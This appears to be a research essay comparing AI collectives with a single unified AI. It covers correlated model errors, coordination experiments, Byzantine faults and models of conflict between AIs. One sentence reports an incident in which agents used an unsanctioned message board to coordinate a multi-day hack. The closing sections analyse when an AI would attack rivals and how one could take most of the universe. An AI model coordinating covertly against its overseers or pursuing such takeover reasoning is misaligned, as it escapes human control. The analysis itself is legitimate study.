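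Errors in forecasting seem to be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and gives an average error correlation of 0.77, so the three count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The same events tend to surprise everyone, but this can't explain all of the correlation, because the typical figure for human forecasters is only 0.1 to 0.3. That human figure comes from earlier research, though, and probably from different questions.

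The largest study is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one public set of multiple-choice results covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, covering 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. These rates show that models from different developers share many specific misconceptions, although they are not the r in the formula. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture.

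They also simulated twenty firms that each picked a language model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not every shared rejection was a mistake.

Copies of a single model are more alike still. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how many different answers a team effectively produces. Thirty debating copies of a small Qwen model effectively produced about 1.2 different answers on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on mathematical word problems. Thirty copies that only rechecked their own answers produced about six on the word problems. This measure includes correct answers, so a low number can simply mean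 that every copy is right. But when they looked only at whether the copies were right or wrong on the same questions, they again found a limit that adding copies couldn't raise.

Each time copies exchange answers, they become more alike, so the collective loses some of its independence. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's model, each answer that an agent reads removes a fixed share of the remaining disagreement. If agreement starts at 0.5 and each answer removes 10% of the disagreement, agreement rises to 0.67 after four answers and 0.86 after twelve. Reading twelve colleagues once should therefore have about the same effect as reading four colleagues three times. In their tests, teams with the same product of colleagues and rounds reached similar agreement, especially when the agents already agreed on most questions.

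### Whether stronger models are becoming more alike

Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after controlling for company, architecture and size. Bertalanič and Fortuna found a similar pattern within the Qwen family, where copies of a larger model were more alike than copies of a smaller one on all three of their tests. Stronger models may have learned most of what the available text can teach and fail only where that text is misleading. But if a test's answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the correct answer. Such questions make up a growing share of a model's errors as it improves, so some of the apparent convergence may come from the tests.

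Newer studies are harder to interpret. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), the average agreement score is 0.178 between pairs of models from 2026 and 0.056 between pairs from 2024. However, the 2024 models were mostly open and included no leading model, while half of the 2026 models were leading ones. Among leading models alone, the score rose from 0.104 in 2025 to 0.222 in 2026, but each figure is based on at most ten pairs. *The One-Word Census* (2026) covers 105 models' answers to requests such as naming a dance or a colour. Newer models tended to give more conventional answers, but this trend became too weak to distinguish from chance when small models and flagships were analysed separately.

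Models may also agree more because they are more often right. Researchers have found that different language models give different numbers when measuring features of a text, such as how evasive a speaker is. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that two models from 2026 counted the relevant items much more consistently than older models because they counted more accurately. Even so, the two models' results correlated at only 0.61.

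*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares models' open-ended answers using 25 measures of content, wording, layout and style. Between 2024 and 2026, the answers that any one model gave to the same question became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed clearly. Answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 that changed clearly. Earlier work, which used a single score for overall similarity of meaning, had found that different models' answers were becoming more alike. Qiu and colleagues think such a score hides many differences. Their measures concern how models write, so a group of models could differ on all of them and still make the same factual errors.

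The evidence that stronger models share more errors is fairly good, though the best of it comes from models released by early 2025. For a collective, it may matter more whether copies of the same model are becoming more alike. If they are, a group made only of copies gets fewer and fewer distinct opinions from the same number of agents.

### Mixed groups against the best single model

Mixing models lowers the correlation between errors. Combining three model families (Qwen, Llama and Ministral) raised Bertalanič and Fortuna's ceiling from 1.2 effective answers to 1.9 on hard multiple-choice questions, and from 1.8 to 2.9 on word problems. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) cites evidence that models from different families are much less correlated than models from the same family.

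A mixed group has to include weaker models, though, which can outweigh the benefit of mixing. Suppose three models with independent errors vote on a yes-or-no question. If one is right 80% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right about 74% of the time, which is worse than the best model alone. If the three are right 70%, 65% and 65% of the time, the majority is also right about 74% of the time, but this is four points better than the best model. Mixing therefore helps only when the models are close in skill, and it helps less when their errors are correlated.

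The nine judges in Kohli's study gained almost nothing from voting:

| Question set | Vote of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

A vote among judges with the same individual skills but independent errors would have scored about 94% on MNLI. Giving better judges more weight closed little of the gap between the actual vote and that figure. The vote also used nine calls per question, while the single judge used only one. However, nobody knows beforehand which judge will be best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI but scored only 68.3% on MNLI, so a user who had chosen it for its SNLI score would have done better with the vote.

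The value of a mixed group depends a lot on how it chooses among its answers. At least one of Kohli's judges was right on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, but the vote was right on only 720. Each question had three possible answers, so some judge would often be right by luck, and 949 overstates what the group knew. But when a program can check the answers, as with mathematical proofs, one member that thinks differently can be enough to solve a problem, even if the others would outvote it.

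*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Of four team set-ups on a reasoning test, the one with the most varied output, equivalent to 1.52 independent sources instead of 1.20, also had the most accurate votes, with 87.5% correct instead of 81.3%. The second most varied set-up did worse than the third, so accuracy did not always rise with variety. The comparison also does not show whether the best single model could have matched the best team with the same computation.

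### Whether copies cooperate by default

Copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers learned in training) but can have different aims. If the buyer and the seller of a house each use a copy to negotiate, one copy will argue for a low price and the other for a high one. Copies that have no aims beyond their instructions will have the same conflicts as the people who instruct them. Even two copies that work for the same company may have separate tasks, and one may have a reason to help the other only if doing so also benefits its own task.

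Developers could train copies to treat each other's tasks as their own. But anyone who could fake a message from another copy might then be able to manipulate the whole group. Such training might also remove useful variation between the copies.

Early evidence on large groups was encouraging. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) tested whether groups of agents could agree on a choice when they had no information favouring any option. With 50 agents, some models always reached full agreement and others never did. The outcome depended on how strongly agents followed the majority, which varied with the model's abilities and the group's size. Above a certain size, groups stopped reaching agreement, but the most capable models could agree in larger groups than people typically can. In this test, as with the station clock, agents succeed by all doing the same thing. Later experiments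 have tested agents that need to do different things.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents repeatedly decided, without communicating, whether to use a resource with room for only one or two. An agent scored a point if it used the resource when there was enough room or stayed away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. With four agents and two places, groups of larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Agents that tossed coins would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds, and a controller that picked two agents each round would never have overloaded it. Mori and Johnson think that agents that reason alike about the same history make the same move.

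The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities that Mori and Johnson gave the agents. In runs with three agents and one place, all using larger models, cautious agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds and optimistic ones in 89%. A sentence of instructions can apparently change a group's behaviour more than switching models does.

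Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied a similar game in which seven agents ran very small models from three families. When places were scarce, learning agents with different models did worse than every group except identical agents that also learned. When there was room for most of the agents, they had almost no overloads. When agents could also join others with similar tendencies, they usually formed two groups of three and left one agent alone. A group of three overloads a resource with two places but fits easily into one with four. However, the "identical models" that did best under scarcity were not language models. Johnson calculated their results as if each agent went with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, information the real agents didn't have.

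*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) is the clearest test of copies of one model. In the last round of its game, nine agents each had one job left and chose between a server that could process six jobs and one that could process two, so the group could finish eight. All nine ran the same model and read the same text, which showed that the larger server had just recovered from a failure. With four of the five models tested, the agents sent nearly every job to the larger server, which finished six, and left the smaller one largely unused.

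The agents made no factual mistake. Each was right that the larger server was working, but they all acted on this in the same way. Identical agents with identical inputs have identical probabilities of choosing each server, and the best they can do without other help is to choose the larger one about 74% of the time, which would finish 7.4 jobs on average. Ezaki and colleagues then added a number to each agent's text, without explaining what it was for. The table shows the average number of jobs finished:

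| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

With the first two models, different numbers led the agents to make different choices, although the overall share of jobs sent to each server hardly changed. The other two models mostly ignored the numbers. In another test, telling each agent which server to use for which numbers raised the average to about 7.5 with Sol and Haiku. Such a convention takes very few tokens, but someone has to think of it in advance.

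Each agent in this experiment cared only about its own job, but a shared goal was not enough to make copies divide the work in an earlier experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. The whole group shared a loss, yet reasoning agents that all saw the same identifier still made the same choice. Private random numbers led them to make different choices.

Agents can also cooperate when nobody wants them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned shared message board to coordinate a hack that lasted several days.

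### Shared goals and different beliefs

Agents can be alike in what they want or in what they believe, and these have different effects:

| | Same beliefs | Different beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Same goals | Copies of one model vote on a diagnosis | Doctors with different training discuss one patient |
| Different goals | Two heirs agree on what a house is worth, and both want it | Rival firms back different technologies |

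Different goals lead to bargaining and cheating, and add little accuracy. Different beliefs also take effort to resolve, but they allow one agent to notice another's mistake. The best collective would therefore probably combine shared goals with different beliefs, like the doctors.

In principle, agents with the same goal can still have read different things and reason in different ways, but these differences may not last. If the agents also trust each other, they have good reason to pool what they know, and their beliefs will then tend to converge. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, agreement on the word problems rose from 0.51 to 0.78 when copies debated. A group could delay this convergence by having its members work separately before they share their findings. A single decision-maker could do the same with its own parts, as Millidge proposes for exploration within one system.

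Existing evidence suggests that agents can hold different beliefs, but only to a limited extent. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, yet their errors on the same task correlated at 0.39. Mixing three families helped in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, but thirty agents still counted as fewer than three independent ones. In the server experiment, private numbers changed what the agents did but not what they knew. It seems much easier to get similar agents to act differently than to get them to make different mistakes.

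Training might make the agents differ more. Qiu and colleagues found that a model's own writing habits appear during the later stages of training, after it has learned from a large body of general text. Developers could therefore make several different models from one base model without training each one from scratch. But this finding shows only that later training changes style, and misconceptions learned from the general text might remain in every version.

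Existing experiments can't separate the effects of goals and beliefs, because mixed teams also differ in skill and in how much computation they use. A better experiment could train ten copies of one model, five each on a different collection of documents and five all on the same collection. The experimenter would adjust the copies until all were equally accurate when working alone. Some groups would be told to maximise the group's score, and others would have each agent maximise its own. This gives four kinds of group, matching the cells of the table.

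Every group, and a single agent running the best version, would have the same total number of tokens, including those for messages. The tasks should include questions with checkable answers, where different beliefs ought to help, and problems like the one with two servers, where agents have to spread out. The experimenter would measure the correlation between errors before and after the agents talk. If different documents cut that correlation from 0.8 to 0.4, five agents would count as 1.9 independent opinions instead of 1.2. The experimenter would then check whether this gain outweighs the tokens the group uses to reach agreement, and whether it remains after the agents have shared what they read.

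## Distance, breakdown and conflict

Nearly all the experiments so far ran over short distances on working machines, and nobody tried to sabotage them. A long contest between a collective and a single decision-maker might involve longer distances, breakdowns and sabotage.

### How long a signal takes

No signal can travel faster than light, which travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second. The table shows the minimum time a one-way message can take and how many steps a processor completes in that time if it takes one step every nanosecond (a billionth of a second).

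| Distance | Least delay | Processor steps meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Across a chip (1 cm) | 0.03 nanoseconds | 0.03 |
| Across a data centre (300 m) | 1 microsecond | 1,000 |
| Halfway round the Earth (20,000 km) | 67 milliseconds | 67 million |
| From the Sun to the Earth (150 million km) | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 500 billion |

Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a message takes about 100 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth.

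A centre that must receive a report of an event and send back an order needs at least two such trips. Suppose a circuit breaker in New Zealand must open within 100 milliseconds of a fault. A controller in London can't order it to open in time, because the report and the order together take at least 125 milliseconds. A centre can control events this way only within 15,000 kilometres if the deadline is 100 milliseconds, and within 150 kilometres if it is one millisecond.

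Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, applied this limit to minds. A human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so a similar artificial mind running at human speed could be up to about 30,000 kilometres across before delays slowed it down. A mind that thought a million times faster would have to fit within 30 metres. Sandberg suggested that larger minds could work like the brain, where fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement by themselves and slower high-level systems step in when necessary. People often believe they consciously started actions that lower levels began several hundred milliseconds before they became aware of them. Sandberg conjectured that a mind with many more levels could be far larger and still experience itself as one.

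The parts of a big system could also stay in step, but only by working slowly. According to *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a later blog post about giant computers, a planet-sized system with all its parts in step could take only about 25 steps a second. Alternatively, the parts could stay in step only within smaller regions, as Millidge proposes for a single system.

Heat also pushes large computers towards this arrangement. In one of the post's examples, a sphere that cools only through its surface can have a radius of 470 metres at full speed. Slowing every operation to 3% of full speed cuts the heat from each cubic metre to a thousandth, so the radius can reach 470 kilometres. The larger sphere contains a billion times as much matter, so the two don't have equal resources. But each of its operations uses only about a thirtieth of the energy. A system with plenty of matter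 and little energy should therefore spread out and work slowly. It would then have a huge number of parts that must work without waiting for each other.

Distance therefore weakens the argument that a controller could imitate any group of agents, because the controller no longer sees everything in time. It can still give each distant part a rule in advance, as it could with the vans, but finding the best rules is the extremely hard planning problem that Bernstein and his colleagues studied. A collective faces delays too, because when its members have to agree on something, those on opposite sides of the Earth need at least 67 milliseconds to receive each other's votes. So distance favours distributed control, which either side can use, but gives no advantage to having separate goals.

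### Delay in organisations

Information also gets older while someone interprets it. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), Radner modelled managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged an organisation by how many managers it used and how long it took between receiving information and carrying out a decision.

More managers can reduce this delay only up to a point. One clerk who takes a minute to add two numbers needs 1,023 minutes to total 1,024 sales reports. If 512 clerks work at once, they can do 512 sums in the first minute, 256 in the next, and so on, finishing in ten minutes. Extra clerks can't make it any faster, because each minute's sums depend on the results from the minute before.

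Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, used this kind of calculation to compare two ways of sharing out a supply among shops whose needs keep changing. One central office can collect figures from every shop and set all the allocations. Alternatively, the central office can share out the supply among divisions, and each division can then supply its own shops. He assumed that communication was free, so any advantage for the divisions had to come from the time it takes to compute. For 1,024 shops and 32 equal divisions, his formulas give these results:

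| | One central office | Centre with 32 divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data used to choose between shops in one division | 14 periods | 9 periods |
| Age of the data used to choose between divisions | 14 periods | 18 periods |
| Operations | 3,073 | 3,201 |

With 4% more computation, the divisions can use much fresher data, although the centre's overall picture gets older. *Elements for a Theory of Teams* and the work that followed it explained decentralisation by the resources needed to move information. *Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* argues that delegating decisions can be worthwhile even when sending messages uses no resources.

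The gain from adding divisions depends on how fast needs change. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt, 2002) models the value of an office as proportional to (s − 1) × b^L, where s is the number of shops or offices directly below it, L is the age of its data, and b, between 0 and 1, measures how well old information predicts the present. If b is 0.9, the single office in the example is worth 234 units and the hierarchy with divisions 389, or 66% more. If needs change more slowly and b is 0.99, the values are 889 and 932, a gain of only 5%.

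The same formula shows when it's better to have no centre at all. With b at 0.9, each division office is worth 12.0 units, but the central office above them is worth only 4.7 because its data are so old. If running an office costs 0.2 units for each direct subordinate, or 6.4 for each of these offices, the single office yields 29 units after costs, the full hierarchy 178, and 32 independent divisions 180. Van Zandt concluded that delay and administrative costs together limit the size of organisations. This supports separate decisions, though in this example the advantage over the hierarchy is only 1%. His organisations also can't trade with each other, and trade would probably favour smaller ones further.

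A large firm might try to avoid the limit by copying what several small firms do. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) explains why this can fail. A firm that chooses one level of output has to forecast the total demand from all its sales offices. Each division can forecast its own part as quickly as a small firm could, but adding up the forecasts takes time, so they are older when the firm uses them. If the firm instead lets each division choose its own output, it has in effect become several firms. Size can still be an advantage when information about one office helps to forecast demand at the others, because a large firm can use that information many times.

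A single decision-maker could probably avoid the limit by using the model Hanson describes, in which the centre rarely steps in, because keeping the power to overrule its divisions uses almost no computation.

Van Zandt also found that faster managers make larger and more centralised organisations worthwhile, the opposite of the effect of a faster-changing world. AI could process reports far faster than people, but its competitors would also react faster. This would make the world change more quickly, as Van Zandt and Radner point out for information technology. Whether AI favours larger organisations therefore depends on whether it speeds up managers more than it speeds up change in the world around them.

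### Lost parts, lost centres and liars

Losing an ordinary part affects both systems in much the same way. If ten of a thousand machines burn out, either system loses 1% of its computing power and has to reassign the work. Central control may even help with this, as it did when the simulated crawler had a faulty sucker.

Losing the centre is more serious, because parts that depend on its orders stop or continue with outdated ones. A centralised AI can reduce this risk by keeping spare centres. Suppose each centre uses 5% of the computing power and has a 1% chance of failing in any month. Two spares would use another 10%, and if failures were independent, all three centres would fail in the same month about once in a million months. The risk would be higher if the centres shared a building, because one fire could destroy all three.

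The spares also need a way to detect when the centre has failed. If a cable breaks, a spare may take over while the centre is still running, and the parts would then get conflicting orders from both. One solution is to have three controllers and give control to any two that can reach each other. A collective without a centre doesn't need these backups, but many collectives still depend on a single part, such as a shared record or one power supplier.

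A part that sends false information can do more harm than one that stops working. In 1982 the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease described this as the Byzantine generals problem. A commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat, but any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order.

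Three generals can't manage this if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports that he was told to retreat. If the second lieutenant is lying, the first has to attack to obey a loyal commander. If the commander is the traitor and sent different orders, the second lieutenant has to retreat, because he can't rule out that the first is lying, and attacking would split the army. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell whether to attack.

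With four generals, one of them a traitor, the three lieutenants tell each other what orders they received, and each loyal lieutenant follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, a lying lieutenant can give the other two only one false report each, so each of them still has two votes for attacking and one for retreating. If the commander is the traitor and orders two lieutenants to attack and one to retreat, the lieutenants report their orders honestly. Each then has two votes for attacking and one for retreating, so they all attack.

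In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors. If the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, three are enough against one traitor, because a lieutenant can show the others the exact order he received. But signatures reduce the number needed only if the generals know how long messages can take. If messages can be arbitrarily late, nobody can tell a traitor who stays silent from a loyal general whose message is still on its way. The group then needs 3f + 1 members even with signatures.

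This protection uses part of an equal budget. When four machines all work out the same decision, three-quarters of their computing power goes into repeating work. But most decisions don't need this protection. If 5% of the useful work needed it and was done on four machines, with the rest done on one, a budget of 1,000 units would produce about 870 units of useful work.

A single decision-maker can have the same protection without becoming a collective. Airliners, for example, have long carried several flight-control computers that check each other. A single decision-maker may also need less protection, because its parts would send false information only after a fault or sabotage, whereas members of a collective with different goals may have reasons to lie. The protection does little for either system if all four machines have the same flaw, because all of them then count as faulty under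 the theorem.

### One weakness in every part

Farmers who plant one variety everywhere take this risk. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the maize crop in the United States. Most of the maize carried the same inherited trait, which made hybrid seed cheaper to produce but left the plants vulnerable to the fungus.

Copies of one program are even more alike than maize plants. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a way into any given design. If a thousand machines share one design, there is a 10% chance that the attacker takes all of them. If the machines are split evenly among ten designs, and the chances are independent, the attacker still takes a hundred machines on average, but the chance of losing more than half of them falls from 10% to about one in 7,000.

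Diversity also has disadvantages. The attacker now has a 65% chance of getting into at least one design, so it's important that a break-in can't spread to the others. The ten designs also have to share one budget for testing and repairs. If this raised each design's chance of a break-in from 10% to 30%, the average loss would triple to 300 machines, and the chance of losing more than half the machines would be about 5%.

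Defences need not come from diversity, as Millidge's example of pesticides shows. Uniformity has one advantage for defence, because the same repair works on every copy. But the repair has to reach the copies before the attack does, and an attack can spread through software about as quickly as a repair can.

A single decision-maker could run ten designs too, but all ten would have to obey its centre, so anyone who could forge the centre's orders would control them all. The decision-maker could reduce this risk by requiring several separately built components to approve each important order, but giving those components the power to refuse would make the system more like a collective.

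### Fighting together or one at a time

Around the start of the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out why an army should avoid fighting in separate parts. If two forces have strengths A and B, and every unit destroys enemy units at the same fixed rate r, then A falls at the rate rB and B at the rate rA. A² and B² therefore both fall at the rate 2rAB, so A² − B² stays the same throughout the fight.

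Suppose a united force of strength 1 fights an equally strong rival that has split into n equal parts, and meets the parts one at a time. Each part has strength 1/n, so defeating it reduces the square of the united force's strength by 1/n². After the united force has beaten all n parts, the square has fallen by 1/n, and the force still has √(1 − 1/n) of its strength.

| Parts of the divided rival | Strength left to the united force |
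|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 |

For example, 1,000 soldiers who fight two groups of 500 in turn have 866 left after the first fight and 707 after the second. If both groups attack together, the sides are even.

Small failures of coordination are very damaging under this law. If a tenth of a collective's strength goes into coordination, or a tenth of its members stay out of the fight, the united force wins with 44% of its strength left. If those members change sides instead, the united force keeps 63% of its original strength.

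The square law assumes that every unit can hit any enemy unit, that all units are equally good, that neither side gets reinforcements, and that each fight continues until one side is destroyed. In a narrow pass, where only a few soldiers can fight at a time, both sides lose equal numbers and the united force gains nothing from meeting its enemies in turn. Strong defences also help a divided side. If a defender destroys attackers k times as fast as an attacker destroys defenders, a united force that attacks n equal parts in turn ends with √(1 − k/n) of its strength. The divided side wins if k is greater than n, so two parts need k to be more than 2 and ten parts need it to be more than 10.

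The divided side loses because its parts fight at different times. Allies who arrive together do as well as one army, and a single decision-maker can lose distant parts one by one if those parts have to wait for help from the centre.

### When attacking pays

In the models by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the outcome depends on timing instead of strength, and an attack succeeds if it is ready before the rival's defence. Suppose an attack and a defence each take an average of ten days to prepare, with a standard deviation of three days. If both AIs start on the same day, the attack has a 50% chance of being ready first. If the attacker starts five days earlier, the chance rises to 88%.

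They expect attackers to have the advantage when neither side has invested much. Suppose a program has a hundred flaws and each side has time to find one. The defender repairs the flaw it finds, so the attack fails only if both sides found the same one, which happens 1% of the time. But once the defender has repaired all hundred, the attacker has no flaws left to exploit. Millidge thinks the balance in computer security generally favours defence, especially with AI systems doing the defending, although he suspects a superintelligent attacker would be very powerful.

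An AI that could win might still prefer not to attack. If it values eliminating its rival at 100, leaving the rival alone at 10, and a failed attack at 0, it should attack when it thinks its chance of success is above 10%. If others would refuse to trade with it after a failed attack, lowering the value of failure to −100, it would need a chance above 55%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that AIs will usually attack if failure carries no substantial penalty.

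The more AIs there are, the harder it is for any one of them to become the only one left. An attacker with a 90% chance of beating each rival has only a 35% chance of beating ten, if the chances are independent, and it also has to divide its resources among ten attacks. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has further reasons to defend, because its own attack is less likely to work and another AI may strike first. However, the models also apply within a collective whose members have different goals, so each member has to guard against the others as well as against the unified AI. The unified AI has a single decision-maker and doesn't need these internal defences.

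The models leave out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this by arguing that AIs would have reasons to misrepresent their abilities and couldn't trust each other to keep promises. A reliable way to merge would remove much of these problems, and they accept that valuable trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word. Each AI in the models also makes one decision without knowing what the others have chosen, so rivals can't form an alliance in response to a threat.

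### Coalitions against a leader

Millidge thinks such alliances are the main reason to expect several AIs to survive. In the strategy games he uses as a comparison, human players see that a growing leader would become unbeatable, so they ally against it. After many changes of alliance, they usually end up in two blocs of nearly equal strength. He expects something similar among AIs that start at about the same time, unless one gains a decisive advantage very quickly.

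Under Lanchester's law, a leader with strength 2 can beat three rivals of strength 1 one at a time and still have half its strength. If the three ally and fight together, they win and keep about three-quarters of theirs.

The rivals have to combine before the leader becomes stronger than all of them together. If four AIs start equal and the leader grows 12% per period while the others grow 10%, the leader becomes as strong as the other three combined after about 61 periods. If the leader grows 50% per period instead, this takes fewer than four periods.

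An alliance might not form, because each rival would prefer the others to do the fighting and the leader could offer one of them a separate peace. Millidge himself notes that players in a game can talk instantly and mostly want to win, while historical states communicated slowly and also cared about other things. He thinks coalitions became the main check on the strongest European powers only around the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. AIs might also avoid conflict by agreeing to divide resources in proportion to their power.

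The coalition argument also applies poorly to the data centre. In a strategy game, the leader is usually only somewhat stronger than each of the other players. With equal resources, the unified AI is as strong as all thousand agents together, so an alliance needs nearly all of them to match it.

Human allies have sometimes dealt with this by accepting central control for a limited purpose. In 1918 the Allied governments put the French general Ferdinand Foch in charge of strategy on the Western Front, but each national commander could still appeal to his own government against Foch's orders. A collective of AIs could do the same, and its members would remain separate agents as long as they could still refuse orders.

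The agents might not need an alliance if they were very far apart. Millidge expects defence to have the advantage in space, since an attacker would have to travel a long way to dislodge an AI that had spent a long time preparing. A collective spread over many star systems could then survive a much stronger rival without defeating it. But its members would first have to get there, and an AI that could stop the others from launching spacecraft for long enough could take most of the universe without conquering anyone.
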